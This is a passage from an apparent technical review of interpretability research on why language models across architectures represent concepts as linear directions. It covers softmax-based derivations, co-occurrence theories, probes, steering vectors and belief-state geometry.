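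Mankash and colleagues also used the modified model for a small steering test. They took seven coordinate values that were high after "A right angle is 90" and added them, at 1.5 times their size, after "A rectangle has four". The most likely next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". Adding the same values at 500 random sets of coordinates never had this effect. The researchers chose the example and the strength during development, so the test shows that such an edit is possible but not how often it works.

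Sparse autoencoders could measure how much features overlap without depending on the coordinates. Mankash and colleagues trained them on the dense and modified models but not on the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Yap used autoencoders on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for steering and did not include a comparable dense model. A direct test would be to train autoencoders of the same design on a dense and a mixture-of-experts model with the same training data, then compare how much their features overlap and how accurately they reconstruct the activations.

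## How next-token prediction could produce linear directions

Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all learn to predict the next token, and all end in an unembedding and a softmax. Several theories attribute linear directions to these shared properties alone, or to the statistics of the text.

### From log-odds to a direction

Let h be the last activation vector, after the final rescaling, and let u_a be the unembedding vector of token a. The softmax gives

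p(a) = exp(h · u_a) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels Z, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(a) / p(b)] = h · (u_a − u_b)

The left side is the log-odds between the two tokens. It is a linear function of h, no matter what kind of network computed h.

Now take two contexts that differ in only one concept, such as a hostile review and the same review rewritten to be enthusiastic, and let Δh be the difference between their activations. The rewriting changes the log-odds by Δh · (u_a − u_b). Suppose this change is always 2 for "great" against "awful", which multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, and also always 2 for "love" against "hate". If the unembedding differences of the two pairs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), then Δh = (x, y) has to satisfy

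x = 2 and x + 0.5y = 2

The only solution is Δh = (2, 0). Rewriting any review in this way must move the activation by this vector, so sentiment has a direction. The two shifts do not have to be equal. If they were 2 and 3, the activation would move by (2, 2) in every context.

In three dimensions, the same pairs might have the differences (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0). The move is then (2, 0, t), where t can be any number and can vary between contexts. One review might move by (2, 0, 5) and another by (2, 0, −5). These moves affect both word pairs in the same way, but their cosine similarity is −0.72. Adding (2, 0, 0) would still steer both reviews correctly, but the model's own differences between positive and negative text would not be parallel. A third pair with the difference (0, 0, 1), such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", would determine t, so the move would be constant only if sentiment always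 shifted the odds of this pair by the same amount.

The derivation therefore depends on how constant the shifts are. By Bayes' rule, they are constant if the concept and the rest of the context are independent once the next token is known. Real text often violates this condition. For example, enthusiasm in a film review usually makes "good" more likely as the next word, but after "The film was not" it makes "bad" more likely.

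### A model in which concepts generate tokens

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear directions arise in a simplified model of text. In this model, each token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. If royalty and gender were the only concepts, the tokens would be "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token is "king" or "queen". The language model has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token, which are trained directly rather than computed by a network, and it applies a softmax to their dot products.

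Their first theorem concerns differences between tokens. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the trained model's log-odds for "queen" against "king" and for "woman" against "man" both equal the overall log-odds of the two genders. Then for all these contexts

f · (g_queen − g_king) = f · (g_woman − g_man)

The two token differences must therefore be equal, except for components perpendicular to all these context vectors. This would explain the analogies researchers found in the word vectors of an early recurrent network.

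The condition holds if all concepts are independent, which is rare in real text. The theorem is also uninformative for an evenly balanced concept, because the log-odds are then zero and the part of the difference it covers has zero length. It excludes contexts that state the concept, because the log-odds are then infinite. For example, if the text has already said that the ruler is a woman, "king" has a probability of zero.

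The second theorem, on gradient descent, covers such contexts. Take one context that says only that the concept is present, with vector f₁, and one that says only that it is absent, with vector f₀. Keep both vectors fixed and train only the tokens. For a pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, let Δ be the difference between their vectors. The relevant part of the loss is

L = exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

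This loss can always fall further, so training keeps making Δ longer. Suppose f₁ = (1, 1), f₀ = (−1, 1) and Δ = (a, b). Then L = e^(−a)(e^(−b) + e^b), which falls as a grows and, for any given a, is smallest when b is zero. One token pair might start with Δ = (0.1, 0.3) and another with (0.2, −0.4), which point in very different directions (cosine −0.71). After enough training, both point along (1, 0), regardless of their starting values or the concepts' probabilities.

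A third theorem shows that if training also changes the context vectors, f₁ − f₀ comes to point the same way as the token differences. Adding a vector found by comparing contexts would then raise the scores of the matching tokens, as a steering vector should.

These proofs need a long list of assumptions:

| Assumption | Needed for | Real text and models |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts are binary, with a graph describing which ones depend on each other | All results | Months and places have many values |
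| Each combination of concepts has its own token | All results | Some words have several meanings, and most combinations have no single word |
| A context affects the next token only through the concepts it fixes | All results | Contexts often make a concept likely without fixing it |
| Each context has its own trainable vector | All results | A network computes the vectors with shared weights |
| Training covers every context and token | Most results | Training text covers only a small part of the possible contexts |
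| Log-odds match the concept's overall log-odds wherever it is open | First theorem | Fails for many dependent concepts |
| The loss covers only two contexts, with different vectors and a suitable step size | Second and third theorems | Training covers all contexts at once |
| The two context vectors stay fixed | Second theorem | Training changes them |
| Vectors start perpendicular and equally long | Third theorem | Roughly true of random vectors with many entries |

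Jiang and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by simulating data with three to seven concepts that had random dependencies between them. They trained the context and token vectors to predict all the concepts' values when some were hidden. For a given concept, the average cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.997 among token differences, 0.97 to 0.985 among context differences, and 0.97 to 0.99 between the two kinds. The vectors also stayed reasonably linear when some contexts or tokens were missing, when the vectors had fewer dimensions, and with a different training algorithm. Linearity therefore didn't require independent concepts in these small simulations.

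Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B, using the same sentences in two languages. They averaged the differences between the two versions' context vectors and compared this average with 27 directions computed from pairs of tokens. The French–Spanish difference was most similar to related token directions, as the theory predicts, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulation. Language is also a favourable case, since it affects the probability of almost every next token. They conclude that linear representations are not specific to an architecture, but this conclusion comes from their proofs, since LLaMA-2 is a dense transformer and they tested no other design.

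Later work does not require a separate token for every combination of concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned vectors are approximately a linear transformation of the concepts' log probabilities given the context. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) extends this to a linear mixture in which each concept contributes separately.

This version supports linear probes better than it supports fixed steps. A yes-or-no concept with probability p contributes two numbers, log p and log(1 − p). Their difference is the concept's log-odds, which a linear probe can read exactly if the mixture is reversible. But raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the two numbers by (1.61, −0.59), while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changes them by (0.59, −1.61), so the activation follows a curve as p rises.

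### Which solution training prefers

Many parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some rather than others is called its implicit bias. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, derives this bias for a model with fixed context vectors and a trainable unembedding. If "doctor" follows a context in 60% of cases and "lawyer" in 20%, the difference between their scores approaches log 3 ≈ 1.1. The token "run" never follows this context, so its score keeps falling relative to theirs. The unembedding grows without limit in the direction that best separates the tokens that follow each context from those that never do. This requires context vectors that allow the unembedding both to match the observed frequencies and to separate the tokens.

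In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) also analyze context vectors that are learned during training. They find that if two contexts are followed by the same set of tokens, their vectors end up pointing in the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ. A concept that changes which tokens are possible, such as the language of the text, should then affect the vector's direction more than one that only changes their frequencies. However, neither paper proves that a concept shifts the vectors of different contexts in parallel directions.

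Zhao and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and 128-dimensional activation vectors. Their main results assume that the model has at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Large models are far from meeting the first condition. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions.

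A more recent theory disputes that alignment has to become perfect. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks that learn two concepts, such as shape and colour. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between "square minus circle" among red objects and the same difference among blue ones. In a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, the alignment at the end of training is

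α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs depend on the combination of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they depend on shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. If either ratio is zero, alignment is perfect. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, alignment is 0.67. The word "not" creates this kind of dependence in text, because it makes the effect of sentiment depend on what else the sentence contains.

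Imperfect alignment limits how well a probe works in new contexts. If a shape probe trained on red objects would misclassify 2.3% of blue ones at perfect alignment, it would misclassify about 9% at an alignment of 0.67, according to the paper's approximation for normally distributed scores.

Yang and colleagues also find that depth improves alignment, while two common nonlinear functions, including ReLU, weaken it. Architecture could therefore affect how linear a concept is, even if its rough linearity comes from the training task. Their networks were trained to minimise squared error on a simplified dataset, so the result does not contradict the theorems for softmax training, but it is a reason not to assume that the perfect alignment in those theorems carries over to real networks.

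### What equally good predictors must share

Roeder and colleagues proved that if two models give exactly the same probabilities in every context, one matrix converts the final vectors of one model into those of the other, provided that the vectors have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. A linear map sends parallel vectors to parallel vectors, so if a transformer and a recurrent model met these conditions, a concept with a direction in one would also have a direction in the other.

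*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both conditions. Without them, a linear map connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way, like the third entry in the sentiment example. Within the connected parts, a property such as being readable with a linear probe holds either in all models with the same probabilities or in none.

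They also prove when two unembedding differences are parallel within the part that matters. This happens exactly when, for some fixed number β,

log [p("easy") / p("easiest")] = β log [p("lucky") / p("luckiest")]

in every context. Whether the vectors are parallel then depends only on the probabilities, and a model that has learned its text well gets those from the text.

These results explain why good models' representations should agree, but not why those representations should be linear. The proofs also cover only models that assign identical probabilities over the same vocabulary, not nearly identical ones, and real models always differ somewhat.

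Marconato and colleagues note that plots of the main directions of variation in real models often show parallel differences, even though the free parts of the vectors could be large enough to hide them. Something else must be keeping those parts small. The researchers suggest the choice of dimension, the training algorithm or the architecture, so their theory allows for an effect of architecture too.

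### Directions from word co-occurrence

Another account starts from how often words appear near each other. Word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word from such pairs, makes the dot product of two word vectors approximately equal to

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. If "she" is five times as common near "woman" as near "man", it is then also five times as common near "queen" as near "king". The same holds for every other neighbouring word, though with different ratios, so "queen" minus "king" has to equal "woman" minus "man". The argument has the same form as the softmax derivation, with neighbouring words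 in place of contexts.

The co-occurrence account can also explain shapes other than straight lines. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that the frequency with which two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle and, by the same principle, historical years along a rippled curve. A linear probe can still recover the year from that curve, with an error that shrinks as the probe uses more dimensions. They found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Co-occurrence statistics may therefore explain both linear directions and the circular layout of weekdays in transformers, which is a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis.

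The circle survived even when they removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the order of the months can be reconstructed from enough such words.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same approach to categories. Words that are closer in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", appear together more often. They derive from this that the largest direction of variation among categories should separate broad groups, such as plants from animals, and the next ones narrower groups, such as birds from fish. They confirmed this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding. Park and colleagues had explained such geometry by its usefulness, since it would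 let a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart's result makes that explanation less necessary, although a model might still use the geometry this way.

The co-occurrence theory gives each word one vector, whereas a language model's activation depends on the whole context. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In Gemma, for example, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The theory is therefore more convincing for months, places and categories than for the truth of a sentence, which depends on how its words combine.

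### Middle layers and attention

The softmax derivation applies only to the vector that the unembedding multiplies, whereas many successful probes and steering vectors work in middle layers. A middle layer also contributes directly to that final vector through the residual stream, which may lead it to represent concepts in a form that the unembedding can use. But the later layers are nonlinear and could convert a concept into that form from a different one. The derivation is weakest for concepts that the model uses in intermediate steps but never outputs, such as Seattle in Wang and Reid's Space Needle question. Co-occurrence might help explain linear structure in the early layers, because it can also shape the input vectors, but neither account includes a proof for the middle layers.

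None of these derivations involves attention. Jiang and colleagues give each context its own vector without specifying how a network would compute it. Thrampoulidis notes that the fixed context vectors could come from a transformer or an LSTM, and Zhao and colleagues also mention state-space models. Comparing transformers with recurrent models trained on the same text can therefore help show whether attention contributes something that the theories leave out.

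## What agreement across architectures shows about the cause

Researchers have found linear directions for some concepts in transformers, LSTMs, Mamba, RWKV, hybrids and mixture-of-experts models. The theories that derive such directions from next-token prediction do not depend on attention, so they seem to explain the agreement. The inference from the agreement to the training objective has three premises:

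1. The same kind of linear directions appears in attention-based, recurrent and mixture-of-experts models.
2. These models share no relevant cause except the training objective.
3. The linear tools that researchers used to look for the directions did not produce the finding.

Agreement across architectures can help rule out a cause of linear representations that some of the models lack, but it can't choose between causes they all have, so it can't show on its own that the training objective is the cause. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in three explanations: attention, the objective and the statistics of text. Suppose also that the probability of finding linear directions in Mamba, which has no attention, is 10% if attention is the cause and 90% if either of the others is. Finding them lowers the probability of attention from 33% to 5% and raises the other two to 47% each. Testing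 more recurrent models trained with the same objective on the same text would not separate those two.

### How similar the directions are

In direct comparisons, probes work about equally well in Mamba and transformers, and the features of Pythia, a transformer, match Mamba's almost as well as they match those of a second Pythia model. Refusal has been studied in more architectures than any other concept. A difference-in-means direction controls it in dense transformers, Mamba, a hybrid and mixture-of-experts models, and probably in RWKV. But refusal is an awkward example for a theory that next-token prediction causes linear representations, because chat models learn much of this behaviour after pretraining, often with other objectives.

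Architecture also affects how models represent language. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compared how transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks organise linguistic information. Different families can share a broad pattern, but models of the same family tend to be similar. This loose agreement makes attention an unlikely cause of linear representations, though architecture could still affect which concepts are linear and how clearly.

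### What the models share besides the objective

Mixture-of-experts models help least in narrowing down the cause. Most of them keep attention, the residual stream and the softmax, so finding a concept direction in one rules out little more than the dense feed-forward network as the cause. Mamba and RWKV lack attention, and the early recurrent networks usually lack both attention and a residual stream.

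Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, varied several of the shared factors one at a time. They trained language models with four architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its input vector. The tokenizer gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They scored the probes by

κ = (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

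so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe 100%. A κ of 85.4% means that the probe was right 86.9% of the time. AdamW and Muon are two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training.

| Model | κ with AdamW | κ with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| LSTM | near 0 | – |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39% | – |

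A linear probe could recover nothing about a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors until Fu and colleagues added residual connections. Even without them, the vectors contained a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and it was stronger than the transformer's. But numbers with the same last digit differed so much that the ten groups overlapped.

A residual stream is not necessary for every concept. Radford and colleagues read sentiment from a single-layer recurrent network, and Giulianelli and colleagues read and corrected grammatical number in an ordinary LSTM. Those concepts help to predict many words, whereas a number's last digit is rarely useful in ordinary text, so a weaker model may never learn it. Fu and colleagues' LSTM had about half as many non-embedding parameters as the other models. Residual connections also make deep networks easier to train, so they may have helped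 by making the LSTM a better language model. A shallower, four-layer LSTM also failed, which is some evidence against that explanation.

The training text matters at least as much as the architecture. Fu and colleagues varied the text while keeping the objective and architecture the same. The transformer's score fell from 85.4% to chance when they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to how common each number is. It fell to 28.8% when they instead replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text.

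Because the objective acts only through data, the claim that it causes linearity can be read as a claim about predicting ordinary text. But some linearity appears without next-token prediction. Vectors built from counts of which words occur near each other scored 27.1%, and word2vec scored 29.3%. A transformer that could never use one number to predict another still reached 45.0%, so next-token prediction seems to add to what the co-occurrence statistics provide.

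All the language models in these comparisons end in a softmax, so their agreement can't show whether the softmax helps cause linear representations. It probably does, since the usual linear account of steering, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on, starts from the softmax of a dot product. But it is unlikely to be the whole cause. The count-based vectors involve no softmax, and in Giulianelli and colleagues' LSTM, a linear correction at the subject worked even though the subject's number passes through several nonlinear updates before it affects the verb's score.

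Changing the optimiser raised the scores of two models and lowered Mamba-2's, with shifts of 3 to 13 points. Neither optimiser is therefore necessary, but the choice can matter more when the task doesn't determine how the model should represent numbers. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into blocks of three, and each block of the answer is a sum that starts again from zero at 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 gives 300 and carries 1. In these models, linear probes read the last digit almost perfectly with either optimiser. With sums below 1,000, each number is a single token and nothing wraps around. The probes then stayed near chance, and the patterns in the vectors depended on the optimiser and the random seed.

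Networks trained on the same data with the same objective can store information in different forms. Csordás and colleagues' small GRUs learned a mostly linear code when given blank inputs, but not when given their own outputs. Wider GRUs had linear subspaces even when given their own outputs. Language probably favours linear storage more than this task's random tokens do. If so, linearity depends on the text and the model's capacity as well as the objective.

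### Whether linear tools produce the result

A linear probe with many inputs can fit even arbitrary labels if there are few enough examples. Radford and colleagues' network has 4,096 units, so a probe on all of them could split up to 4,097 texts into any two groups, unless the texts' activations are affinely dependent. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples. They can also use a control task, in which the probe is trained on random or shuffled labels, and an untrained network, to measure how much a probe can decode when the network has learned nothing. If a probe does equally well on the untrained network, its success on the trained one is not evidence of learned structure.

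The best results for recurrent models are unlikely to be artifacts of the linear tools used to find them. Radford and colleagues classified sentiment using a single unit. Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal direction reduced unsafe answers in RWKV far more than a random direction of the same size. Linear tools also fail in some cases, such as the small GRUs and most of the factual relations in Mamba, so they do not find a direction for every concept in every model.

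Some other measures more easily give false positives. Fu and colleagues found that the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text have the same repeating pattern as the models' vectors. They prove that such a pattern is necessary for a linear readout but not sufficient. For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 5 lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. Each odd number lies 1 above the even number before it, so the pattern repeats every two numbers and the odd and even means differ by 1, but no single threshold separates odd from even.

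Two linear tools may also find different directions for the same concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, presented at ICML 2026, by building steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a dense transformer, using four methods and five layers. Shukla then broke each vector down into sparse autoencoder features and checked whether the concept's own feature was among the top 20. The best rate was 0.4%, or about four concepts, which was not significantly better than chance. If the autoencoder had 16,384 features, 20 random ones would include the right feature for about one concept in 950.

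The steering vectors that changed the model's behaviour most were nearly perpendicular to the matching autoencoder features. Other steering vectors overlapped mainly with features for formatting and syntax. This is strong evidence against treating a steering vector as the single correct direction for its concept, but weaker evidence against linearity, because steering vectors and autoencoder features are both directions. Two models with different architectures may therefore seem to share a direction when examined with one tool but not with another.

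The mismatch has several possible causes. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the difference between two activations mixes several concepts whose directions overlap, so it need not resemble any single feature. An autoencoder may also split a concept into several features. The choice of tokens and layers used to compute the vectors matters too. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed this choice slightly.

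Steering vectors and autoencoder features agree in some models. In a vision-language model, *Line of Sight* (2025) approximated steering vectors for image classes well with fewer than 100 features, and approximations with 20 features steered about as well as the original vectors. The chosen features were active on images of the matching classes. Image classes are more concrete than many concepts in text. *Line of Sight* also judged features by the images that activate them, whereas Shukla looked for one particular feature per concept.

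A probe may also find a real direction that represents something other than its label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions for correctness, safety and social bias follow the probability that the model gives to each answer. They trained correctness probes on pairs of right and wrong answers from four transformers. The labels were correct in both training conditions, but the model gave more probability to the right answer in the first and to the wrong answer in the second. On new questions, probes from the first condition identified the right answer more often than a baseline that uses the model's average log probability, and probes from the second did so less often than the baseline.

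Probes trained only to rank wrong answers by their probability could also identify correct ones. Similarly, in Gemma-3-4B, a steering vector built to favour correct answers favoured the wrong answer whenever the model had initially preferred it.

Paulo and colleagues' "quirky" models do not fit Yu and colleagues' account well, because probes could still pick out the truth when these models gave false answers. Perhaps the fine-tuning changed only the later layers and left the original answer readable in the middle layers. If the account is right about ordinary models, some "concept" directions have misleading names, but they are more closely linked to prediction than they seemed, because the softmax ties answer probabilities to linear directions.

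### Changing the objective, the output or the residual stream

To separate the causes, researchers have to change one factor and keep the rest the same. The table gives the implications for a direction found in current models.

| Change | If the direction remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A different objective | Other architectures should have it if they learn the text well, whatever their objective | Other architectures should have it only if they keep the objective |
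| A different output in place of the softmax | It should survive a change of output as well as architecture | It may be missing from designs without a softmax |
| No residual stream | Classic recurrent networks should have it too | It may carry over to Mamba, RWKV and mixture-of-experts models, but not to classic recurrent networks |
| A different architecture trained on the same known process | It comes from the task, and new designs that solve the task should have it | Each new design needs its own test |

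Masked diffusion models offer the most direct test of a different training objective. These language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, whereas ordinary ones learn to predict the next token. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in diffusion language models, and steering with these features often worked better than in ordinary language models, so useful directions probably don't require left-to-right prediction. This evidence is limited because an autoencoder can return only directions, and because masked models still predict tokens, normally with a softmax, so they change only part of the objective.

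*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often make a diffusion language model by retraining an ordinary language model, as with Dream, because training from scratch is expensive. A diffusion model made this way could have inherited its concept directions from the original model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) therefore includes LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the starting weights.

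*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison possible. It trained one model of each kind with the same data, size, optimiser and number of steps, and released both, so researchers could compute the same difference in means in each and compare its effects. However, each model took less than two hours to train, so the pair may be too small for abstract concepts. There seems to be no comparable test of a contrastive objective, which trains a network to tell matching texts from mismatched ones. The closest result is word2vec's 29.3% on last digits, since its usual training method trains it to tell real word pairs from random ones.

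The missing test of whether the softmax causes linear representations is fairly simple. One could put a small nonlinear network between the residual stream and the unembedding and train the whole model on next-token prediction. The softmax would then force linearity only in that network's output, so any concept direction that still appeared in the residual stream would need another explanation.

### Sequences with a known best representation

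With ordinary text, nobody knows what the ideal representation looks like. Researchers can calculate it for sequences from a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each step. A predictor sees only the tokens. The best it can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state, called its belief, and update the belief after every token:

η′ = η T_x / (η T_x 1)

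Here η is the belief as a row of probabilities, and each entry of the matrix T_x is the probability of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens a, b and c. A predictor's belief is the probability it gives each state. With the paper's settings, a belief that starts with equal probabilities becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after one a. A second a raises the first probability to 0.97, but if the second token is b, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller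 scales.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its last layer to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal those beliefs form, even when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so neither the map nor the architecture produces it alone.

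Riechers and colleagues repeated the test with transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on four processes. In all 16 combinations, a linear map recovered the beliefs from the trained network but not from an untrained one. One of the processes, Mess3, has 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight tokens, while the map has only 257 parameters per output, so it could not have fitted an arbitrary pattern. The recurrent networks had neither attention nor a residual stream, so neither is necessary for a network to represent this kind of information linearly.

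Beliefs are natural coordinates for prediction because if one belief lies halfway between two others, the probability it gives to any future sequence is also halfway between theirs. But this doesn't prove that a network must store beliefs linearly, and the softmax makes the logarithms of the next-token probabilities linear rather than the probabilities themselves. Experiments on Mess3 can't fully distinguish a representation of beliefs from one of next-token probabilities, since in Mess3 those probabilities already determine the belief.

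Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 possible beliefs, several of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer thus keeps information that is useful only for later predictions. The result is weaker evidence that the transformer arranges the beliefs as the theory predicts, because the linear map used all the layers together, and a map with so many inputs can send 36 groups of activations to almost any 36 positions.

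The same geometry appears in a large pretrained model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, with only tokens from such processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs much better than random or shuffled controls. For every process except Mess3, they also recovered the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms would allow. However, a probe trained on one version of a process worked poorly on a very different version, so the model does not seem to use the same directions for every set of rules.

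Different architectures can also reach the same final geometry through different intermediate steps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the final geometry as independent of architecture but explains the transformer's intermediate activations by how attention moves information. A concept that has a linear direction in one architecture may therefore have one in another, even if the best layer for reading or steering it differs.

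Architecture matters more when a network also has to learn the rules from its input. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses sequences that each come from a new process, whose probabilities are encoded at the start. A transformer and Mamba learned to track the hidden state, but an LSTM did not. Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, one for each state. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs cannot update beliefs about a state that keeps changing, but the LSTMs of Riechers and colleagues did so for a fixed process. Agarwal and colleagues' LSTM more likely had trouble reading new rules from the prompt and applying them. A direction found in one architecture can be expected in another only if the second can learn to compute the concept.
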